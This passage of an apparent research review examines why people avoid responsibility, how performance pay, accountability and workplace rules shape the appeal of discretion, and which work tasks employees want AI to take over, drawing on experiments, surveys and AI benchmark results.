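In the main experiment, 14 of the 36 groups ended with an unfair division, so the chance of one was about 39 per cent before anyone acted. Delegating raised it only to 40 per cent, since 8 of the 20 second players who had to decide chose unfairly. The second player's unfair choice then raised it to 100 per cent. The first player had added only 1.1 of the 61.1 percentage points, so if receivers had guessed these figures correctly, they should have assigned him about 2 per cent of the responsibility. But he received about a quarter of the two players' combined punishment. Receivers seem to have blamed him a little for giving up the chance to be fair, though much less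 than they blamed the second player.

The experiment is good evidence that people blame whoever makes a decision, but the offence in it was deliberate selfishness. An adjuster who misjudges an honest claim hasn't taken anything for herself, and people may be more forgiving of her mistake or blame her supervisor for giving her the case.

### Why responsibility can also motivate

Job design theory treats felt responsibility as a reason to do good work, and employees who feel more responsible tend to be more satisfied. Yet in experiments, people will go to some trouble to avoid responsibility. This is partly because responsibility is more attractive when effort improves the result. Herzberg's correspondents could write a better letter by taking more care, but someone choosing between two bad hotels can disappoint her boss however careful she is. Control over the result may also be why Maestas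 and colleagues' respondents preferred individual to team evaluation.

In Hackman and Oldham's model, a job's effect on other people is called task significance and makes the work more meaningful, but in the experiments an effect on others makes people want to hand the decision over. These findings are compatible if both reactions come from caring about the people concerned. Bao and colleagues found that participants who felt closer to their group lost more confidence when deciding for it, although the link was weak. Caring about her customers may make an adjuster find her job worthwhile and also dread refusing a claim. A questionnaire about her job would measure how worthwhile she finds it, while an experiment that let her hand over one unpleasant decision would measure her dread.

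Credit also affects whether people want responsibility, although Steffel told Northeastern University that escaping blame when things go badly matters more to them than earning credit when things go well. Suppose an adjuster's decisions turn out well 95 times in 100. She values credit for a good decision at $1 and would pay $10 to avoid the blame for a bad one. If her employer notices both, responsibility for each decision is worth 45 cents to her on average (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10). If her employer notices only the mistakes, it costs her 50 cents, although her competence and discretion are the same. Bartling and Fischbacher's receivers were like an employer who notices only mistakes, since they could take points away but could not reward a fair decision.

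Surveys of employees also cover people who already have responsibility, while the experiments test whether people want to take it. Anticipating responsibility may be worse than having it. In *Exploring Barriers and Protective Factors in Decision Fatigue Among Clinical Nursing Managers*, one manager interviewed about the Covid-19 pandemic recalled feeling less anxious once she accepted responsibility for her decisions, and said that avoiding it had only added to her stress. But people who found responsibility unbearable may have left such posts or never applied for them. None of the experiments varied control, credit and the effect on others together, so how much each contributes is still unknown.

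It is also hard to say whether responsibility aversion is stronger or weaker in a real job than in these experiments. The stakes can be far higher than a few francs or an ice cream. An adjuster who makes a serious mistake could lose her job, which should make her more eager to pass decisions on. But participants in most of these experiments could delegate without harming their reputation, whereas an adjuster who refers every difficult claim to her supervisor will soon look incapable. She is also paid to decide, and may think it wrong to leave unpleasant cases to someone else.

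The experiments are much better evidence of why people avoid responsibility than of how many employees would refuse it, because they mostly concern single decisions, while a job combines many decisions of different kinds. An adjuster who would gladly hand the claim for the flooded kitchen to her supervisor may still want to settle her other forty claims herself.

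## How do pay, blame and rules change the appeal of discretion?

An adjuster who could settle forty claims herself and pass the worst one to someone else would have an unusually good arrangement. Employers more often hold people responsible for the results of their decisions, through their pay, their chances of promotion or their supervisor's opinion of them.

### Obedience in exchange for steady pay

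In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight imagined a society in which everyone knew what would happen. Any managers there would coordinate other people's work as a routine job, because there would be nothing to judge. But when the future is uncertain, someone has to decide what to produce and bear the loss if the decision is wrong. Knight thought people differ in how far they trust their own judgement and how willing they are to act on it, so the "confident and venturesome" guarantee the "doubtful and timid" a fixed income and keep whatever is left over.

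A fixed income and a duty to follow orders depend on each other. An employer would rarely guarantee a wage to someone whose work he could not direct, because he would have to pay for her mistakes. She would not take his orders without the guarantee, because his mistakes could then reduce her income. Knight concluded that in a free society people who exercise judgement also have to take responsibility for it.

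A fixed wage gives a sensible person a reason to prefer following orders, since her pay stays the same when her boss guesses wrong. Knight attributed the choice largely to temperament, but a worker with rent due and no savings may need a steady wage however confident she is. The wage also protects her only partly, because an employer who guesses wrong often enough will lay her off.

Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, compared employment with a sales contract, in which the buyer pays a set price for a specified service, such as painting a kitchen. A firm that employs a painter can send her to a different building each morning, which is useful if it doesn't know in advance where it will need her. Simon worked out when both sides would rationally prefer employment, and what limits they would put on the employer's authority. In Germany, for example, an employer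 may decide the content, place and time of the work only within the limits set by the contract, any collective agreement and the law, as Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt (2012) point out in *Use and Abuse of Authority*.

A painter who doesn't mind which building she works in loses little by letting her employer decide. That doesn't mean she dislikes having discretion, and she may care a great deal about how she paints.

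### Why more freedom can mean riskier pay

An employer who knows what an employee should do can tell her to do it and check that she has. If he doesn't know, checking that she is busy is not enough, because she may be working hard on the wrong thing. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, argues that firms then let the employee choose what to do and base her pay on results, so that she has a reason to choose well.

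His example is a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. Head office knows how to do business in Canada, so it makes most decisions there and pays the project manager a salary with a small bonus. It knows little about Armenia, so it leaves most decisions to the manager there and ties his pay to the project's profits.

Suppose there are two ways to run a project, and head office can't tell which is better but the manager can. If the profit from each follows the same bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, letting the manager choose adds σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, to the expected profit. Leaving out a small allowance for the manager's own tastes, Prendergast's rule is:

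Delegate and pay for results if σ/√π > the extra cost of measuring results instead of effort

If σ is $100,000, the manager's choice is worth about $56,000, so the company should delegate if measuring results costs $30,000 more than watching effort. If σ is $40,000, the choice is worth about $23,000, which is less than the extra cost, so the company should give orders. More options also favour delegation: with three ways to run the project and a σ of $100,000, the manager's choice is worth about $85,000.

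Economists had usually expected the opposite, reasoning that employees dislike risk, so an employer should rely less on results when results depend more on luck. Prendergast found little support for this in earlier research. Of 11 studies of executives' pay, three found that riskier conditions went with weaker incentives, three found that they went with stronger ones, and five found no clear link. All three studies of sharecroppers, who farm land in return for part of the crop, found that the farmers kept a larger share where returns were riskier.

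Foss and Laursen (2005), in *Performance pay, delegation and multitasking under uncertainty and innovativeness*, tested whether discretion explains the link between uncertainty and performance pay in 993 Danish firms. About 90 per cent of the firms delegated responsibility to at least some employees, and 47 per cent used performance pay. Firms that delegated more widely also used performance pay more widely. Firms that had launched new products, one measure of uncertainty, tended to do more of both. But delegation was not significantly more common in industries with more variable profits, another measure, and it did not fully explain the link.

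DeVaro and Kurtulus (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Risk, Incentives and the Delegation of Worker Authority*, found stronger support in a 1998 survey of British workplaces, where riskier conditions went with more authority for workers, and more authority went with more incentive pay. Once they allowed for differences in authority, the evidence that risk discourages incentive pay became stronger. This suggests that uncertainty gives employers a reason to delegate and pay for results, but that the risk to employees is a reason to limit such pay.

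The results for salespeople were less favourable to Prendergast's argument. In *Price Delegation and Performance Pay*, Lo, Dessein and colleagues (2016) surveyed 261 makers of industrial equipment about how large a discount a salesperson could offer without asking a manager. Salespeople who were on higher commission, more experienced or more capable could offer larger discounts. But salespeople had less authority where demand fluctuated or technology changed quickly. Uncertainty is a reason to delegate only if the employee knows something her employer doesn't, and head office probably understood these changes better than the salespeople did.

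Lo and colleagues also explain why firms limit the discounts salespeople can offer. Suppose a machine costs $40,000 to make, and the most a customer will pay is equally likely to be any amount from nothing to $100,000. At a price of $70,000, the firm has a 30 per cent chance of a sale, which gives it an average revenue of $21,000 and an average profit of $9,000. At $50,000, the chance rises to 50 per cent and average revenue to $25,000, but average profit falls to $5,000. A salesperson who earns commission on revenue, and knows no more about the customer than the firm does, would therefore rather charge the lower price. Performance pay does not make unlimited discretion safe if it rewards something slightly different from what the firm wants.

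All this evidence concerns the jobs firms offer, and we can learn little from it about who would turn them down. Foss and Laursen note that people who don't mind risk may look for risky work. Employees with both discretion and performance pay may therefore be the ones who mind that combination least.

### What the risk costs the worker

Prendergast's model treats workers as indifferent to risk, which keeps the mathematics simple but leaves out a reason to refuse the job. The standard model, which Foss and Laursen set out, includes it. An employee earns a fixed sum, a, plus a share, b, of her output:

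Pay = a + b × output

If luck makes her output vary with a standard deviation of σ, and r measures how much she dislikes risk, the uncertainty costs her:

Risk premium = ½ r b² σ²

The risk premium is the amount of certain pay she would give up to get rid of the uncertainty. In an illustrative case, r is 0.0002 per dollar and σ is $20,000:

| Share of output she receives | Standard deviation of her pay | Risk premium |
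|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.2 | $4,000 | $1,600 |
| 0.5 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Because b is squared, raising her share two and a half times makes the risk cost her more than six times as much.

Suppose this employee earns $60,000 a year and would give up 3.8 per cent of her wage for independence, the average that Maestas and colleagues found. Independence is then worth $2,280 a year to her. If it comes with a 0.2 share of output and the same expected pay, she is $680 better off and should accept. With a 0.5 share, she is $7,720 worse off and should refuse unless the employer raises her expected pay by at least that much.

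The employer has to weigh this cost against the extra effort that a larger share would encourage. If the cost of effort to the employee is ½ k × effort², the share that makes the two of them best off in total is:

b = 1 / (1 + k r σ²)

With a k of 0.00005, the best share in the example is 0.2. If σ were only $10,000, the best share would be 0.5. An employer who offers a 0.5 share when luck matters a great deal therefore puts more risk on the employee than the extra effort justifies, at least if the employee knows no more than the employer about what to do.

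The formula is crude because it treats a good year and a bad year as equally far from the average, and omits whether she could still pay the rent in a bad year. But it explains how someone can value freedom and still prefer a salaried job with less of it. An employer could test this by offering the same freedom on a fixed salary.

### Answering for the method or the result

Salaried employees can still lose a promotion or their reputation over a bad result. Much of that risk depends on whether they have to justify the result itself (outcome accountability) or how they made the decision (process accountability).

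Suppose an adjuster settles 1,000 claims a year and 40 of them go wrong, 10 through carelessness and 30 through bad luck, such as an unusually convincing fraud. She would pay $20 to avoid each reprimand. If her employer reprimands her for every bad result, the reprimands are equivalent to losing $800 a year. If he reprimands her only for careless decisions, the loss falls to $200, but if he also mistakes half of the unlucky decisions for careless ones, it is $500. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why an employee might accept discretion from a supervisor who understands the work and refuse it from one who sees only the results.

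*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on how such ground rules affect what people think and do. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that in most experiments, people did better under process accountability, where they had to justify their method, than under outcome accountability, where they had to justify the result. Those who had to justify their method searched for information more thoroughly, judged probabilities more accurately and were less likely to stick with a failing plan just because they had already spent money on it. One explanation is that they felt "socially safe" as long as they could defend their procedure, while people who had to justify the result were too stressed to think flexibly.

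The advantage of process accountability depends on the kind of decision. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three experiments in which people combined several clues to reach a judgement. Process accountability helped when people could weigh each clue separately, but not when they had to consider the clues together. For example, a fire late at night may be suspicious only if the owner has just increased the insurance.

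Patil and colleagues also doubt that the laboratory results apply to ordinary companies. Participants usually didn't know which procedure the experimenters would approve of, so the safest course was to think carefully. An employee who knows what her manager wants to see can just do that, even if it is a poor way to decide. Experimenters tended to invite people under process accountability to explain themselves in an interview, while some people under outcome accountability only received a bonus for accuracy. The interviews may have made people feel respected, which could account for some of their better judgement.

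Process accountability can therefore make discretion less frightening, but it can also reduce it. An adjuster who has to record why she believed a witness still decides whom to believe. If she has to believe any witness who meets five criteria, she has the clerk's protection but almost as little discretion as the clerk over how to do the work.

### When the safe choice isn't the best one

People with discretion can protect themselves by using it cautiously. In *C. Y. A*, Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) studied defensive decisions, in which someone chooses an option that is safer for herself over the one she thinks is best for the organisation. For example, a manager who has already made up his mind may pay consultants to recommend the same thing so that he can blame them if it fails. Defensive decisions can also be reckless. An investor who buys an overpriced share because everyone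 else is buying it will not be the only one who made that mistake if the price collapses.

Artinger and colleagues asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been partly defensive. The average was 2.5. Eighty per cent reported at least one, and 17 per cent reported at least five.

The question first told managers that such decisions are frequent, which may have encouraged them to find some. But people may be reluctant to admit, even anonymously, that they put themselves before their employer. The administration had about 20,000 managers, and the invitation reached the lower ranks only if their superiors passed it on. Artinger and colleagues think that superiors with something to hide were less likely to forward it, and that the true figure is probably higher.

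Researchers who surveyed managers identify a team's approach to failure as a major cause of defensive decisions. After an error, some teams look for the person responsible, while others look for a way to prevent the next one. However, the managers described both their teams and their own decisions in the same survey, so defensive managers may simply have judged their colleagues more harshly.

*Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence of cause, from an experiment with 315 managers. The imagined situations it used varied in how authentic the leader was and in psychological safety, the belief that one can take a risk or admit a mistake without humiliation. Managers made more defensive decisions when both were low. An authentic leader made up for a lack of psychological safety, but made no further difference where people already felt safe. The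 researchers estimated that defensive decisions cost one organisation opportunities worth 10.8 per cent of its annual revenue, but this was a first estimate, and missed opportunities are hard to count.

In *Defensive Administration*, Battini and Decarolis describe public officials who avoid decisions that would serve the public because they fear personal losses. Such officials may formally have plenty of discretion but little wish to use it.

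Blame makes discretion less attractive to an employee and less useful to her employer. If she chooses what she thinks is best, she risks being blamed for a decision she made on her employer's behalf. She can reduce that risk by choosing the safe option, but she still has the effort of deciding and the discomfort of knowing she could have done better. A rule requiring the safe option would spare her this conflict, although her employer would still get the worse decision.

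### Rules that limit the boss

Rules restrict managers as well as the people they manage. In a 1954 book about a gypsum mine and factory, the American sociologist Alvin Gouldner noticed that written rules spare workers from taking personal orders. They also state the minimum workers have to do, which makes it harder for a supervisor to demand more on a whim. At the factory, managers had to advertise vacancies and let workers apply for them. Supervisors resented this because they could no longer simply give the good jobs to people they liked.

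Gouldner thought only some rules served workers. Managers imposed some on them, workers won others from management, and both sides ignored the ban on smoking except when the fire inspector came. Both sides supported the safety rules, which were detailed and took a good deal of paperwork, so people evidently did not object to rules merely because there were many.

Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt's experiment shows what can happen without such limits. Participants playing the boss could offer a worker a fixed wage either for a task named in advance or for whichever of three tasks they chose later. Choosing later was more efficient, because the most useful task depended on conditions that nobody yet knew. If the boss chose the most useful task, the two shared 160 points, compared with an average of 100 from the best task they could have fixed in advance. But another task always earned the boss 30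 points more and cost the worker 130 points of effort, compared with either 0 or 40 for the most useful one.

In 98 per cent of the open-ended offers, bosses said they would not demand the costly task. When workers could not recognise a boss from one round to the next, bosses demanded it about half the time anyway. Workers grew reluctant to accept open-ended offers, and open-ended contracts fell to about 40 per cent of the total. When workers could recognise bosses and avoid the bad ones, bosses abused their power much less, and more than 80 per cent of contracts were open-ended.

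Most of these workers were apparently willing to let someone else decide what they did if they could trust that person not to exploit them. Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt suggest that unions and labour laws can help where a boss's reputation is not enough protection. They did not test this, but a rule against the costly task would have removed the workers' main reason to refuse. An employee who asks for a strict job description may want the same protection and still want discretion over how she does the work.

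### Who writes the rules?

In 1996 the management researchers Paul Adler and Bryan Borys distinguished enabling procedures, which help people do their work, from coercive ones, which force them to comply. With an enabling checklist, a claims clerk would be able to see why each check matters and how it fits into the rest of the process. She would also be allowed to fix a step that didn't work and depart from the list when a claim didn't fit. A coercive checklist might contain the same steps, but its purpose would be to show her supervisor when she had missed one.

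Adler studied NUMMI, a car plant in Fremont, California, that Toyota and General Motors opened together in 1984. General Motors had run an earlier plant on the site, where about a fifth of the workers were absent on a typical day. NUMMI rehired many of the same people and gave them work that was just as repetitive, with a cycle of about a minute. Industrial engineers had decided how to do each job at the old plant, whereas at NUMMI small teams of workers timed one another with stopwatches, compared methods and wrote the standard themselves. Everyone on the job then followed that standard, but anyone could propose a better one.

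Adler reported that absence at NUMMI fell to 3 or 4 per cent, and that by 1991 about nine workers in ten said they were satisfied. Workers had little discretion while they were on the line, but a good deal of say in setting the standards they followed there. This is some of the best evidence that people can like highly standardised work, but it is weaker evidence about why they liked it. NUMMI also promised to avoid layoffs, and kept that promise when sales fell in the late 1980s. People who had lost their jobs when the old plant closed would have had good reason to value that, regardless of who wrote the standards.

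The American writer Harry Braverman made a more basic objection to standardised work in 1974. He argued that employers break work into simple, prescribed steps to take knowledge away from workers, which makes them cheaper and easier to replace and control. This objection still applies when workers write the steps themselves, because once a team records its best method, the employer can teach it to newcomers or use it to speed up the line.

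The pace at NUMMI was hard. Workers were busy for about 57 seconds of each minute, compared with about 45 at the old plant, and the labour writers Mike Parker and Jane Slaughter called the system "management by stress". After a new model caused a rise in injuries in 1993, safety regulators cited the plant for giving too little attention to the physical strain of the work. A rule that sets the least a worker must do can protect her from a demanding boss, but not if the required work fills nearly every second and leaves her no slack. Whether workers approve of their rules probably depends on who can change them and who gains from the time saved.

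### When freedom lengthens the working day

With fixed hours, people also know when they may stop. In 2013 Melissa Mazmanian, Wanda Orlikowski and JoAnne Yates published a study of professionals whose mobile email devices gave them more control over when and where to work. Because the professionals could answer messages at any hour and chose to do so, colleagues and clients came to expect it. The professionals then found it harder to switch off, even though none of them had chosen to be always available. The researchers called this the autonomy paradox.

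Pay for results can have a similar effect if people don't know whether they have done enough. *Overexertion of Effort under Working Time Autonomy and Feedback Provision* (Dohmen and Shvartsman, 2023) cites surveys and other field data in which people who control their hours work longer, particularly if their pay depends on performance. Such people may just be more ambitious, so Dohmen and Shvartsman tested the idea in a laboratory.

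Participants judged whether the number of dots on a screen was higher or lower than a number they were shown, and earned a bonus of 360 points if they got at least 34 answers right. The regular session lasted about nine minutes and contained 45 questions, enough for about 90 per cent of people to reach the target. Some participants could stop whenever they liked or buy more questions, at 40 points for five. Someone who bought another 15 questions after reaching the target would therefore waste a third of her bonus.

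Those who could not see their score bought significantly more extra work than those who could. Freedom over their hours did not make people feel more stressed and may have made them feel slightly less so, but the task was short and did not compete with family demands. Showing people a running score prevented much of the unnecessary work without limiting their freedom. An employee who asks for fixed hours or a clear quota may likewise want to know when she has done enough. If her employer told her, she might be just as happy to set her own hours.

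## Which tasks do workers want AI to take over?

Employers used to offer most jobs as a package that included the dull tasks. They can now give some of a job's tasks to AI and leave the rest to the employee, so researchers have begun asking workers which tasks they would give up.

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. They asked about 844 tasks from the O*NET database, all of which people can do on a computer. Workers first described their jobs aloud, then rated only tasks they had done themselves. For each task, they said how worried they would be about losing their job if AI could do the task completely, and how much they enjoyed the task, leaving pay aside. They then answered the question used to measure automation desire, "how much do you want an AI to do it for you?", on a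 scale of 1 (not at all), 2 (slightly), 3 (moderately), 4 (a lot) and 5 (entirely).

The average answer was above 3 for 46.1 per cent of the tasks, which Shao and colleagues count as a positive attitude. This is a share of tasks and not of workers. It also depends on where one draws the line, since workers would still hand over a task that averages 2.5 to some extent. Strong feelings were rare. Only 7 per cent of tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6 per cent averaged 2 or less. These are some of the tasks at each end:

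| Among the most wanted for AI | Average | Among the least wanted for AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling appointments with clients (tax preparers) | 5.00 | Tracing lost baggage (travel clerks) | 1.50 |
| Recording corrections to pay (payroll clerks) | 4.60 | Writing stories and articles (editors) | 1.60 |
| Keeping a database of customer accounts (online merchants) | 4.50 | Classifying and cataloguing books (librarians) | 1.67 |
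| Backing up websites (web developers) | 4.20 | Preparing and examining accounts (accountants) | 1.75 |

Most of the tasks workers would give up are record-keeping and scheduling. But they would not give up every routine task. The librarians wanted to keep cataloguing books, even though it follows a standard system.

The exact order of the tasks means little. Shao and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in answers came from differences between tasks, after allowing for workers' backgrounds and attitudes:

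Share due to the task = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + remaining variance) = 0.066 / (0.066 + 1.254) = 5%

The other 95 per cent came mostly from differences between people rating the same task. The researchers collected at most about eight ratings per task on average. With eight ratings, chance differences in who answered would typically move a task's average by about 0.4 points, while real differences between tasks are typically about 0.26 points. The share due to the task rose to 40 per cent in a subset of 238 tasks, but the researchers had picked tasks on which workers agreed and felt strongly, which almost guarantees a higher share.

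Two clerks who do the same work may well want opposite things from AI. If a quarter of employees would be glad to hand over their decisions, the average answer for each task would not show it.

### Why workers would hand a task over

Workers who answered 3 or higher could tick several reasons. In 69 per cent of cases they said automation would free time for higher-value work, and in 47 per cent that it would improve the quality of their work. They called the task "repetitive or tedious" in 47 per cent of cases and stressful or draining in 26 per cent. Workers were somewhat less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed (correlation of −0.28) or tasks whose automation made them fear for their jobs (−0.22).

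When Shao and colleagues asked how people imagined using AI at work, 28 per cent expressed fear or another negative feeling. Within this group, 45 per cent doubted that AI was accurate or reliable, 23 per cent feared losing their jobs and 16 per cent thought AI lacked human qualities. The 45 per cent who doubted its accuracy or reliability were about 13 per cent of everyone surveyed. Stanford HAI's *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary by the university's AI institute, presents the three percentages for this group as if they applied to the whole survey.

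Most participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and others came from LinkedIn and the freelancing site Upwork. They were younger than the average employee and probably more comfortable with computers. Some may have hidden their views for fear of losing their jobs. Participants also didn't have to give up pay, or anything else, to have AI do a task. The survey is good evidence that many office workers would gladly let AI do some of their record-keeping, but it is poor evidence of the exact share of the workforce that feels this way.

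A smaller survey a year later found similarly moderate enthusiasm. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI to judge nine imagined uses of it, each from a different area of life. For workplace tasks, the average answer was almost exactly "a moderate amount", and 11 per cent wanted AI to do the entire task, compared with 25 per cent for communication and 21 per cent for travel. About 62 per cent of respondents viewed AI positively, so the general public may be less keen.

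Trust in the AI made the most difference to how much automation people wanted. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, was associated with wanting about half a point more automation. People who worried that life would become less fulfilling wanted slightly less. Many respondents wanted AI to do most of a task but leave them some part in it. One would let AI find a time for an appointment as long as it asked for approval before confirming. However, only 9 per cent of written answers explicitly mentioned this kind of control.

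### How much help does AI need?

Shao and colleagues also devised the Human Agency Scale, which describes how far a person needs to be involved when AI works on a task:

| Level | What the person does |
|---|---|
| H1 | Nothing, because AI handles the whole task |
| H2 | Gives a little input to improve the result |
| H3 | Works with AI as an equal partner, and the two do better together than either would alone |
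| H4 | Supplies input that AI must have to complete the task |
| H5 | Stays involved throughout, because AI cannot function otherwise |

For example, if a storm damages a roof, an insurer at H1 would let AI settle the claim alone. At H3, an adjuster might inspect the roof while AI estimated the cost of repairs. At H5, the adjuster would have to guide the AI through every step.

Workers rated their own tasks on this scale, and 52 AI researchers and engineers rated the same tasks according to what AI could do at the time. H3 was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers and experts chose the same level for 27 per cent of tasks. Workers chose more human involvement than the experts did for 47.5 per cent, and less for the rest. According to Stanford SALT Lab's project website, *Future of Work with AI Agents*, workers were two levels above the experts on 16.4 per cent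 of tasks. Financial examiners, who check that banks obey the law, most often chose H4 for their tasks, while the experts most often chose H1.

Shao and colleagues conclude that workers want more human agency than the technology requires, but they asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which is a question about what AI can do. A financial examiner who answers H4 may enjoy using her judgement, or she may expect AI to miss a fraud. If she expects AI to miss a fraud, she disagrees with the experts about the technology, and she knows more than they do about examining banks. The experts also did not agree closely with each other, scoring 0.51 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

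AI has also improved a great deal since the experts gave their ratings. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests AI on tasks based on duties that Shao's respondents particularly wanted to hand over. Reporters, for instance, wanted help checking facts against source documents, so one task requires AI to compare several years of water-quality records and identify the communities most at risk. An answer earns credit for a line of reasoning only if every step in it is right. Claude Opus 4, released in the month the survey ended, scored 21.9 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 45.9 per cent. GPT-5 scored 8.5 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 34.6 per cent. The two Claude models were run with the same software, as were the two GPT models.

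Another test compares AI with human freelancers on whole projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the share of projects on which the best AI matched or beat the human rose from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent in under eight months.

The experts' ratings therefore reflect what AI could do in early 2025, and some tasks they thought needed a human partner may no longer need one. Workers' wishes could have changed too, though the direction is hard to guess. An examiner who sees AI catch a fraud she missed may trust it with more of her work, or she may fear for her job and want to hand over less.

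### Is repetitive work pointless?

Many workers want to give up record-keeping, even though earlier evidence suggested that familiar tasks can be restful. Part of the explanation is that workers seem to object most to pointless tasks, and repetitive tasks are not always pointless.

Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, tested this with 202 American workers, who gave 620 ratings of 171 tasks. The researchers took their idea of pointlessness from the anthropologist David Graeber, who argued that many people have jobs that they themselves consider useless. Workers said how far they agreed with five statements about each task:

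- The task feels pointless.
- Nothing important would change if I stopped doing it.
- It does not contribute to my organisation's goals.
- I would be embarrassed to explain it to someone outside my field.
- I do it only to satisfy bureaucracy or appearances.

People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, so Ghia and colleagues combined the answers into a single score. When this score was one standard deviation higher, automation desire was 0.39 points higher on the five-point scale Shao's team used. Workers also thought AI would need less of their help with such tasks, by 0.22 points on the Human Agency Scale.

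The researchers adjusted for which task each person was rating, so the result largely reflects differences between people who do the same task. If two clerks process loan applications, the one who finds the work more pointless will probably be keener to let AI do it. The pointlessness itself may not be the reason, since a clerk who is fed up with her employer might call all her tasks pointless and want to be rid of them.

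None of the five statements mentions repetition, although the highest-scoring tasks tended to be routine and the lowest-scoring ones tended to involve making decisions or coordinating people. But a librarian can catalogue books all day and still think the catalogue matters. Shao's survey offered "repetitive or tedious" as a single option, so the workers who ticked it may have minded only the tedium. Ghia and colleagues add that a task can feel pointless and still be useful, because an organisation may need the resulting record to show that it followed the law.

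Long experience doesn't seem to make workers less willing to hand tasks to AI. In Shao's survey, workers with more than ten years in their occupation wanted slightly more automation (0.23 points) than those with one or two years. People who like their routine may still want AI to take over some of it.

### One task at a time

The surveys cover each task separately, as if the rest of the job would stay the same. They don't specify what the worker would do with the saved time. Most workers who favoured automation expected to spend that time on higher-value work, but an employer might fill it with more disputed claims.

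Wanting to lose one dull task is also different from wanting a job with no easy tasks. Suppose an insurance adjuster spends an hour a day on each of three easy tasks: logging calls, filing photographs and updating addresses. In this invented example, the tedium of each hour costs her $6. The first easy hour of the day is worth $15 to her as a rest from difficult claims, the second is worth $5 and the third only $2:

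| Easy hours in the day | Value of the rest | Cost of the tedium | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $22 | $18 | $4 |
| 2 | $20 | $12 | $8 |
| 1 | $15 | $6 | $9 |
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Losing any one of the three tasks would make her $4 better off, so if a researcher asked about each task separately, she would say she wanted AI to take it. A manager who added up her three answers would expect her to gain $12 from losing all three, but she would be $4 worse off than if she kept them all. The surveys would miss this because they have no questions about combinations of tasks.

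A worker who wants AI to take over a task may not want more discretion in return. A claims clerk might be glad to have AI fill in her forms but still not want to decide who gets paid.

### Which tasks can AI reach?

In Shao's survey, workers' desire to automate a task was only weakly correlated (0.17) with experts' ratings of AI's ability to do it. Researchers who study whole economies usually use measures of AI exposure, which estimate how far AI could do a task or speed it up. A high exposure score does not mean that anyone uses AI for the task.

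*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) asked the same 202 workers how their tasks made them feel. It estimated each task's exposure to AI using an index that matches tasks to AI patents, which indicates what inventors have tried to build. Answers to seven of the 33 questions about a task's meaning and value differed clearly between more and less exposed tasks. More exposed tasks were more creative, made people happier and gave them more freedom over how to do the work. Less exposed tasks involved more awareness of emotions, meeting in person, building relationships and social connection. For example, an art director's first layout for a design is fairly exposed, while a teacher's conversation with a troubled student is not.

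These results rest mainly on ratings by a language model, GPT-4o. Ranjit and colleagues had it answer as a worker in each occupation might, to extend the survey from 171 tasks to 10,131. Its ratings differed from a human's by about 1.1 points on a five-point scale, while two humans typically differed by about 1.0. Including the model's ratings raised a measure of agreement between raters from 0.63 to 0.74, but when the researchers randomly shuffled those ratings among the tasks, the measure still rose by almost three-quarters as much.

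Averaging over thousands of tasks removes random errors but not a consistent bias, such as a tendency to imagine that design work is more fun than designers find it. Ranjit and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with human ratings alone and confirmed six of the seven differences, all except creativity. So the evidence that exposed tasks give people more freedom and happiness is stronger than the evidence that these tasks are more creative. The researchers counted any difference of at least 0.1 points, so the overall differences may be small, although they were often larger within particular sectors.

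The human ratings concern work that people mostly do on computers. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, covers a much wider range, with 754 American occupations. Yu combined 21 O*NET ratings of working conditions into an index of how dull, dirty and dangerous each occupation is, and compared it with two measures of exposure. One, known as AIOE, links uses of AI to the abilities a job requires. The other estimates how far language models could reduce the time that tasks take:

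Exposure = exposure to a language model alone + ½ × extra exposure with additional software

If a model alone could speed up 20 per cent of a job's tasks, and additional software would raise this to 60 per cent, the job's score would be 40 per cent, because the tasks that need the extra software count half. That half weight becomes less realistic as companies build the software. The ratings come from GPT-4, a model from 2023.

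Within broad groups of occupations, an occupation one standard deviation more exposed to language models scored 0.35 standard deviations lower on Yu's index. Most of this difference arises because language models help with desk work, which is seldom dirty or dangerous. After Yu adjusted for physical demands, education, training, experience and pay, the difference fell to about 0.10 and could have been due to chance. When exposure was measured with AIOE instead, the difference fell from 0.53 to 0.19 but was still statistically distinguishable from zero.

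Yu also split dullness into repetitive or machine-paced work and restricted discretion. Occupations more exposed to language models were less repetitive or machine-paced by 0.10 standard deviations, which could have been chance. They restricted workers' discretion less by 0.33 standard deviations, a much clearer result. Yu did not test whether these two figures differed. Yu adjusted only the combined index for physical demands and pay, so some of the link with discretion could disappear after the same adjustment. On the AIOE measure of exposure, more exposed occupations were clearly both less repetitive and less restrictive.

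Some of the dullest jobs, such as housekeeping cleaning, score low on both measures of exposure to AI of this kind. About 41 million jobs, nearly a third of those in Yu's sample, are in occupations with worse conditions than the median and exposure at or below the median on both measures. Robots or scheduling software could still change these jobs, but neither measure would capture that.

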